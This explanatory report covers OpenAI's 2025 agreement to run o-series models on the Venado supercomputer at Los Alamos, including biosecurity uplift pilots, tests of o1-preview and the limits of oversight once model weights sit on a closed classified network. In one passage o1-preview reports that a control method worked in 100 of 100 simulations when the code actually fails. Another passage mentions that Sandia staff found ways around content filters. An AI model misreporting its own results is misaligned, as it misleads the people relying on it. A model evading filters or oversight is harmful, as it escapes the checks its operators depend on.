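# OpenAI's January 2025 agreement with the US nuclear weapons laboratories

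## What OpenAI and the laboratories agreed in January 2025

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at Los Alamos were to share the machine with those at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories. These three weapons laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos published its own announcement the same day. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from these two short announcements, which overlap heavily but differ in a few important places.

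### The weapons laboratories

The US Department of Energy supports 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate most of them, according to the American Institute of Physics directory *DOE National Laboratories*. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The weapons laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the department. Its duties include developing, producing and maintaining warheads, storing those the military has not deployed, and dismantling retired ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2024).

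Livermore guides the design and manufacture of nuclear explosive packages, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, according to a U.S. Department of Defense handbook. Los Alamos works with plutonium and expects to make at least 30 pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, each year by 2030. The United States maintains its weapons without test explosions. Scientists use laboratory experiments and computer simulations to study aging parts, such as high explosives that degrade chemically. Because of this practice, known as stockpile stewardship, supercomputers are used for weapons work as well as general science.

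### Reasoning models, and where a model runs

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, followed by the full o1 and later o3. Together these models form the o-series. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that accompanied the first release, explains that o1 produces a long "chain of thought" before it answers, in which it breaks hard steps into simpler ones, corrects mistakes and tries another approach when the first fails. OpenAI trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with the computing power used for training and for each answer. A laboratory therefore needs a lot of hardware just to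 run such a model at its best.

A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights, but OpenAI did not publish those of o1-preview, which Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists as "closed weights". Customers normally send their questions over the internet to computers that OpenAI or Microsoft controls. Keeping the weights private protects OpenAI's business and also has a security purpose. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, counts unreleased weights among the "high-value targets" for foreign states that lag behind in computing.

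The weapons laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for unclassified work, and Sandia did so without holding the weights. In May 2024 it opened SandiaAI Chat to its staff, the first tool of its kind in the nuclear weapons complex, and allowed them to ask it sensitive but unclassified questions. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up a separate instance of ChatGPT within its own portion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead of buying an ordinary corporate license, so that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or the answers.

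Microsoft still limits how many questions Sandia can send at once and how long the answers can be, and Sandia's engineers had to code in tiny delays to stay within those limits. Microsoft's service also filters content and monitors for abuse. When Sandia's cybersecurity team found ways around those safeguards, it reported them to Microsoft. These restrictions don't seem to have deterred staff. Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI Chat* (2025) reported more than 15,200 users and nearly 4 million inquiries by October 2025.

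The government keeps secret data on classified networks, which have no connection to the internet, so a model that works with this data has to run on a computer inside the network. A copy of the weights therefore had to go onto Venado, or at least onto other hardware inside the network. This is an inference, since neither announcement uses the word "weights". Laboratory staff may not have been able to read or copy the file. In January neither party said who would control it, or whether the model would have filters like those on Sandia's tool.

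Jason Pruet, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, made a broader case for control in *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, an interview with Dickman (2025). Asked whether countries would develop their own AI, Pruet compared it to oil and food, which a nation cannot let others control. He also thought the government had to work with industry because the companies were so far ahead. The Venado agreement is roughly a compromise between these two positions, running a private company's model on a government-owned machine.

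### The published terms

The table compares OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), with Los Alamos National Laboratory's (2025).

| Point | OpenAI | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | OpenAI and "the U.S. National Laboratories" | OpenAI and Los Alamos |
| Model | "o1 or another o-series model" | "latest o-series models" |
| Stated purpose | Scientific research | National security research |
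| Microsoft | Works with OpenAI on the deployment | No mention |
| Users of Venado | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories | The same |
| Network | No mention | A move to a classified network |
| Six uses | Ways the models "will be utilized" | "Some examples of what can be accomplished" |
| Nuclear war and nuclear weapons | A separate paragraph | No mention |
| Scientists at the national laboratories | About 15,000 | No figure |
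| Existing use of OpenAI models | No mention | "Hundreds of applications" |

OpenAI's wording allowed it to supply a model newer than o1, and by August 2025 Venado was running o3. OpenAI also wrote that it would "work with Microsoft", which it described as its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. But Venado is not a Microsoft machine, and nobody explained what Microsoft would do there.

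Only Los Alamos disclosed that Venado would move to "a secure, classified network". The one hint of classified work in OpenAI's text was a mention of OpenAI researchers with security clearances, so someone who read that text alone could have thought the project was open science on a government computer.

The six uses are the same in both texts, word for word, though in a different order:

- basic science that supports American technological leadership
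- the treatment and prevention of disease
- cybersecurity and the protection of the power grid
- energy, including the use of natural resources
- early detection of natural and man-made threats, with biology and cyber as the examples
- fundamental mathematics and physics

OpenAI presented the list as what the models would do, while Los Alamos introduced it more loosely, as examples of what joint work with industry could achieve. Neither version gives a project, budget or date for any item, so the list is more a statement of ambition than a work plan.

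The matching sentences suggest that OpenAI and Los Alamos worked from a common draft, but their announcements differ on nuclear weapons. After its list, OpenAI added a paragraph that named nuclear weapons and committed the company to supporting the laboratories' nuclear security program, subject to a review of individual uses. The Los Alamos article does not contain the word "nuclear", although nuclear weapons are the laboratory's central business. Its headline and opening sentence use the phrase "national security", which at Los Alamos ordinarily includes weapons work. That may fully explain the omission, but neither organization has given a reason for the difference.

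Los Alamos gave more detail about earlier use, reporting that staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models regularly for work including energy research, the design of new materials and the development of quantum algorithms. Its researchers had also tried o1-preview on their own problems in September 2024. The January agreement added access on a classified system, which the laboratory expected to allow "even deeper contributions".

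### Venado

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia chips, on 15 April 2024. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Each combines a conventional processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Venado also has 920 Grace CPU superchips for more traditional scientific computing, each with 144 processor cores and no GPU.

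This mix suits a laboratory that wants to run physics simulations and AI models on one system. Early tests simulated materials atom by atom and astrophysics at high resolution. For comparison, Pruet told Dickman that a typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs.

When the partners announced Venado in 2022, they promised 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion operations per second, of "peak AI performance". Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer* points out that they did not state the numerical precision behind that figure. AI calculations can use less precise numbers than most physics simulations require, and chips process these much faster, so the figure cannot be compared with ordinary supercomputer ratings. The machine's rank is a plainer measure. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described Venado that August as the 19th-fastest supercomputer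 in the world.

At the time of the agreement, Venado was still open to outsiders. In the interview published at the end of March 2025, Pruet said researchers at the University of California, the University of Michigan and elsewhere were using the laboratory's machines, including Venado, and he wanted to expand such partnerships. A move to a classified network would presumably shut out most of those users. Neither announcement addressed this loss of access, although Los Alamos National Laboratory later maintained that the move had been planned from the start.

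### The figure of 15,000 scientists

Several accounts of the agreement mention 15,000 scientists. The number comes from OpenAI, which wrote that the national laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists", meaning the scientific staff across the whole system. OpenAI's next sentence begins "Under this agreement" and discusses Venado and the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI made no promise about how many of the 15,000 would get the model.

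Some news reports combined the two sentences. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists "will have access" to Venado and the models on it, and attributed this to OpenAI. A brief from the news service OODA Loop, *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security*, said more cautiously that up to 15,000 "may be able to access" the o1 series. Axios omitted the number and reported access for three laboratories.

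OpenAI's later description of the agreement supports the narrower reading. A timeline in *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, OpenAI's account of a February 2025 event, describes the January agreement as "enabling access for Los Alamos, Livermore, and Sandia". About 1,500 scientists from nine national laboratories tried OpenAI's models at the event, and most of those laboratories had no share in Venado.

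The figure is uncertain even as a headcount. Ernest Moniz, as outgoing Secretary of Energy, spoke of "more than 20,000 scientists and engineers" in a statement that Berkeley Lab reproduced. Total employment at the national laboratories is over 50,000, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Diversity, Equity & Inclusion at the DOE National Laboratories*. The differences may depend on who counts as a scientist, but OpenAI gave no source for its number. Neither announcement included an estimate of how many people would use the model on Venado.

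### What the parties did not publish

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos released the text of the agreement. The announcements also omit the price, if there was one, and the duration, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI sold or donated the model, or whether it must keep supplying newer ones. They also leave out who would be liable if a wrong answer from the model led to a damaging mistake or if somebody stole the weights.

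It is unclear who signed the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI named "the U.S. National Laboratories" as the other party, but that is a group of 17 institutions under various operators. Los Alamos wrote only of a partnership between itself and OpenAI. Triad, the NNSA or the Energy Department could have signed.

Later publications have not supplied the missing details. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum of understanding that set a framework for further cooperation. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) includes a paragraph on the Venado deployment but does not give its terms. In July 2026 OpenAI set out its contributions to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) lists $4 million in access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000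 researchers, and $3 million in support for two research campaigns. The same post describes Venado but gives no dollar figure for it.

OpenAI's work for the Pentagon is better documented, but only because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained contract records. Using those records, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The records also covered Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) showed in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. No comparable release has made the Los Alamos agreement public, so it is unknown whether the laboratories asked OpenAI for anything similar.

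## The tests at Los Alamos that came before the agreement

Los Alamos began two projects with OpenAI's models in 2024. In July it joined OpenAI in a biosecurity study of whether an AI model could help an untrained person do real laboratory work. In September some of its researchers tried o1-preview on their own scientific problems, apparently without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI cited the biology work when it announced the Venado agreement, but the study's only published results come from an experiment with ten people that most likely ran after the announcement.

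### From written tests to a laboratory

Researchers who study AI and biological weapons usually try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. OpenAI had already measured uplift on written tasks. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered five research questions on different stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

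GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The experts also had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain their larger gain.

The bigger problem was that the written test involved no laboratory work. A person may know that a job calls for mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules by their mass, and even be able to write out the steps, but OpenAI (2024) pointed out that doing it correctly with real samples is much harder. Los Alamos compared learning a laboratory procedure to learning to kick a soccer ball or paint a picture, in a statement printed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI*. The test had also left out images and speech, but with GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, a novice could point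 a camera at the lab bench and ask what to do next.

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a plan to test whether GPT-4o, with its vision and a voice system that OpenAI had not yet released, helped experts and novices carry out standard laboratory tasks and fix problems along the way. The tasks would be harmless but would require some of the same skills as dangerous work. OpenAI's examples were putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells and separating them. The partners wanted to measure how many people finished the tasks and how accurately they worked.

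Gizmodo noticed that OpenAI's description of the plan was mainly about scientists using AI safely, while Los Alamos wrote about biological threats. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) also cited the "mild uplift" in earlier written tests but left out that the gains were not statistically significant. It was also unclear who would take part. Los Alamos gave the danger from non-experts as a reason for the study but mentioned only tests of experts. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the initial experiment would help someone who might have no skill in molecular biology, so the partners may have meant to start with novices.

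### The pilot study

The results took 17 months to appear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone's task was to make common laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took three days, and participants had to pass each day's work before going on to the next. Anyone who failed could try a second time. At the end, the team used mass spectrometry to check whether the bacteria had made proinsulin.

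| Outcome | o1 and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |

The paper does not include p-values, but they are easy to calculate with a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups. Four of the ten participants finished on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, each of the 210 possible sets of four participants was equally likely to be the one that finished. In 110 of these sets, the split between the groups is at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about half the time (110/210 = 0.52).

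Seven people finished within two attempts, four in one group and three in the other. The five confirmed products split three to two. Both splits are as even as possible, so the p-value is 1.0 in each case. With only five people in each group, the numbers of successes would have had to differ by at least four to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

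Human specialists also offered help when people in either group got stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and those who could not continue received brief guidance before their second attempt. A lone attacker would not have this help, which may have raised both groups' results and hidden part of the difference between them. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was poor at revealing uplift because volunteers without AI mostly managed it, but they warned against reading too much into this, given the help.

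The paper also contains a small error. According to the text, one more person in the internet-only group succeeded on the second attempt, but the results table shows two, and only two fits the text's total of three out of five. The table also shows that two people, one from each group, passed the daily checks but had no confirmed proinsulin at the end.

### The red button

In earlier trial runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video, speech and text. They generally ended up relying on the text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions. The volunteers found the system distracting. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and others had trouble setting up the camera.

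The model also frequently told people to press a red button on machines that had none, which the team came to call the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 with text seemed to solve it, but participants then complained that the answers were too long and slowed them down. The team published no success rates for the trial runs, so it's impossible to compare the two systems properly.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested a possible safeguard: if novices depend on a model for help with unfamiliar machines, a developer could make it refuse to give specific instructions for common biology equipment. But this would also block students and others with good reasons to ask. The researchers also argued that studies of this kind should record how people use a model and where they go wrong, instead of aiming for a single yes-or-no answer about uplift. That is a reasonable aim for a pilot, but this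 one produced little such data beyond daily passes and failures and some general observations.

The published experiment was much narrower than the plan. It included no experts and covered only one kind of task. It also tested written answers from a reasoning model, whereas the main novelty of the 2024 proposal was voice and vision. The team had a good reason to change the plan, since the multimodal system worked badly, but no one has yet published a numerical answer to the partners' original question.

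### What the partners said about the results

In its announcement of 30 January 2025, OpenAI called the biology project a "successful earlier collaboration" that had assessed the risk of advanced models helping to create bioweapons. The main experiment had probably not taken place yet, because its participants were encouraged to use "deep research", a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. That feature launched on 2 February, three days after the agreement (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). Los Alamos may have had early access. OpenAI lists Miles Wang and Tejal Patwardhan, two employees thanked in the paper for technical assistance, as contributors to deep research. Without early access, "successful" could refer only to the trial runs or to how well the two organizations had worked together.

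Deep research also makes it harder to call the experiment a test of o1. The feature ran on an early version of o3 at launch, so some participants may have had help from a stronger model.

Los Alamos made a bolder claim in July 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) says the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", but it gives no results and does not mention that there were only ten participants. In the December paper, the laboratory's own scientists wrote only that measuring uplift would take more people and that the results were "consistent with" it, though they are also consistent with no uplift.

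Three days after the date on the paper, OpenAI again described the project as a study of multimodal systems and gave no results. It used much the same description in July 2026. OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice for the pilot, but Los Alamos paid for it from its internal research fund. The paper's four authors all work at Los Alamos.

### A larger trial

A much bigger experiment suggests what the pilot could have missed. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.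 The AI group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Unlike the volunteers at Los Alamos, they had no human guidance on the tasks.

The AI group did better in some parts of the work. About 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

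In the pilot, people with o1 were three times as likely to finish on the first attempt, a ratio above that whole range. After two attempts the ratio fell to 1.3, close to Active Site's estimate, but the numbers were so small that the match could easily be luck. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Most of the Los Alamos volunteers finished theirs, compared with about 6% of Active Site's participants.

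Hong and colleagues acknowledged that their trial was also too small. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were around 6%. The results make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Some observations resemble the red-button problem. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

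Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025, partway through the trial. OpenAI's safety document for the model, *GPT-5*, says the company chose to treat the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without waiting for "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Five days with o1-preview

The other Los Alamos project had little to do with biological weapons. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, researchers from the laboratory were at a meeting at the University of Michigan. They dropped their agenda to discuss the new model and then organized a quick study, which Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*. Almost twenty researchers each chose a serious technical problem and tried to solve it with o1-preview.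 They received the assignment the day after the release and had five and a half days, although most took only three working days.

The participants covered 16 challenges and rated the model on five questions, on a scale from one to five. They judged 80% of the solutions acceptable or better and 40% strong or better. Most compared the model to a master's or PhD student, a few to an undergraduate, and one to a postdoctoral researcher. They mostly gave it modest scores for new ideas. All but one rated access to such tools as important or essential for their teams, but the question asked them to take into account the improvements they expected over the next few years.

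Many also thought they had worked at least twice as fast. These were personal estimates by people who had chosen their own problems, and nobody did the same work without the model for comparison. Pruet and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a rigorous study.

One of the successes concerned a theory of color that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published in 1920. He treated colors as points in a curved space, where the distance between two points shows how different the colors look. A researcher wanted to calculate the shortest paths in this space for a realistic set of colors. o1-preview quickly wrote a program for a simplified case but could not adapt it to the realistic one. After much back and forth, the researcher worked through the derivation by hand and found a wrong sign, and the model then corrected the program. The work took two days, including the time spent on the error,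 instead of an estimated two weeks.

The clearest failure was in control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems such as aircraft or machines stable. The problem involved an unstable system whose response to the controls reverses at unknown times, like a car whose steering wheel sometimes turns it the wrong way. The researcher had solved this as part of a PhD, in work published in 2012. o1-preview could draw on many relevant methods, but its first solution did not work, and its proof contained a key error. The researcher then asked it to test its ideas in simulations, and it reported that its first ten attempts had failed. After further prompting, it produced a method and reported that it had worked in 100 out of 100 simulations. When the researcher ran the code, the system went out of control. The model attributed this to numerical errors and rewrote the program, which failed in the same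 way.

### The security findings

Several of the challenges related to security, but none involved designing a nuclear weapon. Los Alamos published the whole report. The researchers gave o1-preview 23 cybersecurity puzzles from a training program run by the national laboratories. It did considerably better than GPT-4o, but Pruet and colleagues called the puzzles "toy problems". Another researcher used o1-preview to decide where to place sensors on a power grid, and its solutions beat several traditional methods on five standard test systems. In a protein-design exercise, both o1-preview and GPT-4o suggested a natural toxin as a possible ingredient and proposed ways to make it less toxic.

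Two challenges were closer to nuclear work. One dealt with criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions in places that handle nuclear material. Specialists use computer models to set a safe limit and must allow for errors in those models. A researcher was looking for a statistical justification for one way of allowing for these errors. o1-preview didn't find it unaided, but one of its earlier answers was similar enough to the right formula that the researcher guessed the connection. The model then proved the guess correct almost instantly, using an approach the researcher would not have considered at first.

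The other was designing targets for laser fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The weapons laboratories use fusion experiments in stockpile stewardship. The researcher asked o1-preview and GPT-4o for designs, simulated them, and gave the models the results so that they could improve the designs. After about ten simulations each, both had designs that produced around 10^16 neutrons, short of the researcher's goal of 10^17. In the researcher's earlier work, an ordinary optimization method had gone well beyond 10^18, although it had reached only about 10^17 in its early stages.

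o1-preview's explanations sounded like those of a professional designer, but some had the physics backwards. The researcher, who had a decent background in the field but was not an expert in it, worried that such errors were "just wrong enough to be able to miss", especially for someone working quickly or who knew more about AI than physics. Even so, the researcher was "very impressed" and thought the model could be valuable as a sounding board for experts. This is probably the report's most relevant warning for the weapons laboratories, where a plausible mistake could be costly.

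There is no sign that OpenAI took part in the study. The researchers used a model that OpenAI had just released, and they mention no help or money from the company. The Energy Department's catalog entry for *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* lists only authors from Los Alamos and the University of Michigan and names the NNSA as the sponsor. OpenAI later included the report in a timeline of its work with the national laboratories, but described it as a Los Alamos publication.

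The same timeline shows that contacts increased after Los Alamos issued the report on 16 October 2024. Two weeks later, researchers from Los Alamos and Livermore visited OpenAI to discuss how reasoning models could help national science, and on 6 December people from OpenAI visited Livermore's laser fusion facility. The Venado agreement followed eight weeks later.

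## The installation on Venado and the nuclear work

In May 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. Keating (2026), who visited the laboratory the following January, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The article confirms that the laboratory received a copy of the model, which the January 2025 announcements had only implied. Keating did not report who controls the copy now, whether OpenAI encrypted it, or whether the company could take it back. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not mention the delivery in their own announcements.

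### From delivery to launch

The sources date Venado's move to the classified network differently. In January 2025 Los Alamos wrote only that the machine would move. By 8 May the move was under way, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), although Mark Chadwick, the associate director for simulation and computation, was already saying it had "happened quickly". On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory placed the move "earlier this year", while Vox placed it in August, possibly taking the month from the launch announcement. A move that began in May and ended in August would fit all of these accounts, but nobody has published a timetable.

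It is unclear whether o3 ran on Venado before the machine moved to the classified network in August. Vox reported that scientists initially used "the system" for many kinds of research, and that the move opened it to weapons work. If "the system" means o3, the model's weights may have spent about three months on a machine that was outside the classified network and that university researchers had used earlier that year. If Venado moved first, o3 may have run only on the classified network. The laboratory's wording in August fits this second possibility a little better, since the laboratory mentioned the move first and then described the model as running "now".

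That announcement, on 28 August 2025, was the public launch. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but referred to the "latest o-series reasoning models" where Los Alamos named o3. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, so o3 was no longer its newest model.

According to Vox, researchers at all three weapons laboratories type their questions on desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Neither the laboratories nor OpenAI has published how many people use the model or how much each laboratory uses it. Officials did not let Keating try it. Venado has no internet connection, so o3 presumably cannot search the web there and has to rely on its training and what staff give it.

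### The nuclear clause

OpenAI described the nuclear work in one short paragraph of its January announcement. The company said the laboratories' nuclear security program aims at "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and "securing nuclear materials and weapons" around the world. The partnership would support this program, subject to "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

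The stated purpose covers only part of what the weapons laboratories do. Securing nuclear materials usually means guarding plutonium and enriched uranium against theft, keeping track of them and detecting smuggling. OpenAI did not mention the maintenance of US warheads, although scientists also use Venado to simulate exploding warheads. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could argue that reliable warheads reduce the risk of war, and "securing" weapons could include protecting them from accidents. But a reader new to the subject would probably not infer the warhead simulations from OpenAI's description.

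The conditions are also worded loosely enough to cover anything from a strict approval process to an occasional meeting. OpenAI did not specify who does the review. The words "from OpenAI researchers" may apply only to the consultations, in which case the laboratories or the NNSA could be reviewing their own uses. "Selective" might mean that few uses pass, or that only some are reviewed. Consultation normally means advice, and OpenAI did not claim a right to block a project.

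### What officials have said about the uses

Since the launch, officials have described work that goes beyond the purpose stated in OpenAI's clause. Much of it is stockpile stewardship, which relies partly on data from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. A typical problem is predicting how long a plutonium pit will last, because radioactive decay slowly damages the metal and leaves helium inside it.

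| Use | Who named it | Connection to OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Studying plutonium aging | Los Alamos, August 2025 | Planned use of Venado, in the announcement that o3 was running |
| Guardrails against biological threats | Los Alamos, August 2025 | The same |
| Simulating weapons under stress | Gary Grider, to Vox | Venado's work in general; o3's part is unclear |
| Less reactive or less toxic high explosives | Mike Lang, to Vox | A possibility for AI tools in general |
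| Components that are cheaper, easier or safer to make | Mike Lang, to Vox | The same |

Grider told Vox that scientists could give a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and then watch it explode in a thousand different ways. The laboratories ran physics simulations like this on supercomputers long before they had language models. o3 could help by writing the programs or suggesting what to simulate next, as o1-preview did with fusion targets in 2024, but no official has confirmed that it does. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects AI on Venado to raise confidence in the nuclear deterrent by making simulations faster and more detailed, but does not specify which AI models.

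It is also unclear how much nuclear data o3 can access. Vox reported that the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, and that the old test results are now used to train AI. The classified network makes this possible, but Keating did not establish whether anyone had retrained o3 on the test results. Grider showed Keating a store of magnetic tapes holding data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network.

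Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, gave examples that come closer to weapons design. Lang wondered whether the laboratory could make a high explosive that does not react when dropped, or one without toxic chemicals, and whether it could make some components of the deterrent cheaper. Lang did not mention any finished product. The boundary between stewardship and design is unclear, because changing a material in an old warhead may count as maintenance but also alters the design. Scientists then have to show without a test explosion that the altered weapon works.

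The president makes launch decisions, and the laboratories do not command nuclear forces. No published account of Venado describes the models as having a role in those decisions. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants AI to decide on a nuclear attack.

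According to the same article, seven of the 26 challenges in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission concern nuclear weapons and national security. They include tracing radioactive material to its source, searching old test records, and speeding up the handover from the groups that design weapons to those that produce them. The department therefore wants AI to help develop weapons, but the article does not connect OpenAI's models with any of these challenges.

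### Oversight on a closed network

OpenAI has not explained how its two conditions work on Venado, so any account of how they work there is inference. When a model runs in the cloud, the company that operates the service can filter questions, keep records and cut off a customer. But the laboratory operates Venado, and OpenAI cannot connect to it from outside.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models would run only in the cloud so that OpenAI could "independently verify" that the military kept to the agreed limits. OpenAI would also run and update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses. It has not described anything comparable for Venado.

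Some controls could still work there. The laboratories could submit projects for approval before starting them. OpenAI researchers with security clearances could visit and read records of the questions, if the laboratory kept and shared them. OpenAI could also have installed classifiers alongside the model, though someone would have to bring in updates by hand. If OpenAI objected to a use, its strongest sanction would probably be to withhold newer models, since it could not switch off the existing copy remotely.

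A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would still refuse them after its weights were installed on Venado. But a weapons laboratory has little use for a model that refuses questions about explosives, so it may have wanted a version that refuses less. A contract document that Biddle obtained, which includes wording about "minimal refusal rates", suggests that the Pentagon wanted such a version. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected that wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

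OpenAI also wrote in February 2026 that it had at first held back from a contract for classified use because its safeguards were not ready. Yet by then o3 had been running on a classified network for at least six months. OpenAI may have meant only contracts with the Pentagon, or it may have considered laboratory research less risky than military operations.

In later statements, OpenAI left more of the oversight to the government. In July 2026 it published principles that cover existing national security partnerships as well as new ones, so they should apply to Venado (OpenAI, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). OpenAI accepted that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wanted government officials to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warranted them. It also required human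 judgment over the use of force but did not mention nuclear weapons.

In August OpenAI went further, writing in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". This makes it less likely that OpenAI regularly checks what the laboratories do with the model. It does not contradict the January 2025 promise of a review, because a company can turn down a particular use without overseeing the government.

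OpenAI, Los Alamos, the NNSA and Vox have all described the Venado project, but none has reported a completed review, a rejected use or a safety evaluation on the classified system. This could equally be because the work is secret or because no reviews took place.

### OpenAI's rules on weapons

OpenAI's general rules forbid customers to develop weapons, which is in tension with having a nuclear weapons laboratory as a customer. Until January 2024, the rules also barred military use. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed that ban, although the company said its policy still prohibited developing weapons.

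In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) repeated the weapons ban and described a formal process in which its product policy and national security teams assess each proposed national security use. This process may be the review mentioned in the nuclear clause. OpenAI revised its rules on 29 January 2025, the day before it announced the agreement. Its changelog describes the revision only as a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws" and does not mention Los Alamos.

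OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including nuclear weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose. The October 2025 version already required that approval. The current rules also allow OpenAI to grant a partner an exception for a particular use, sometimes with written conditions.

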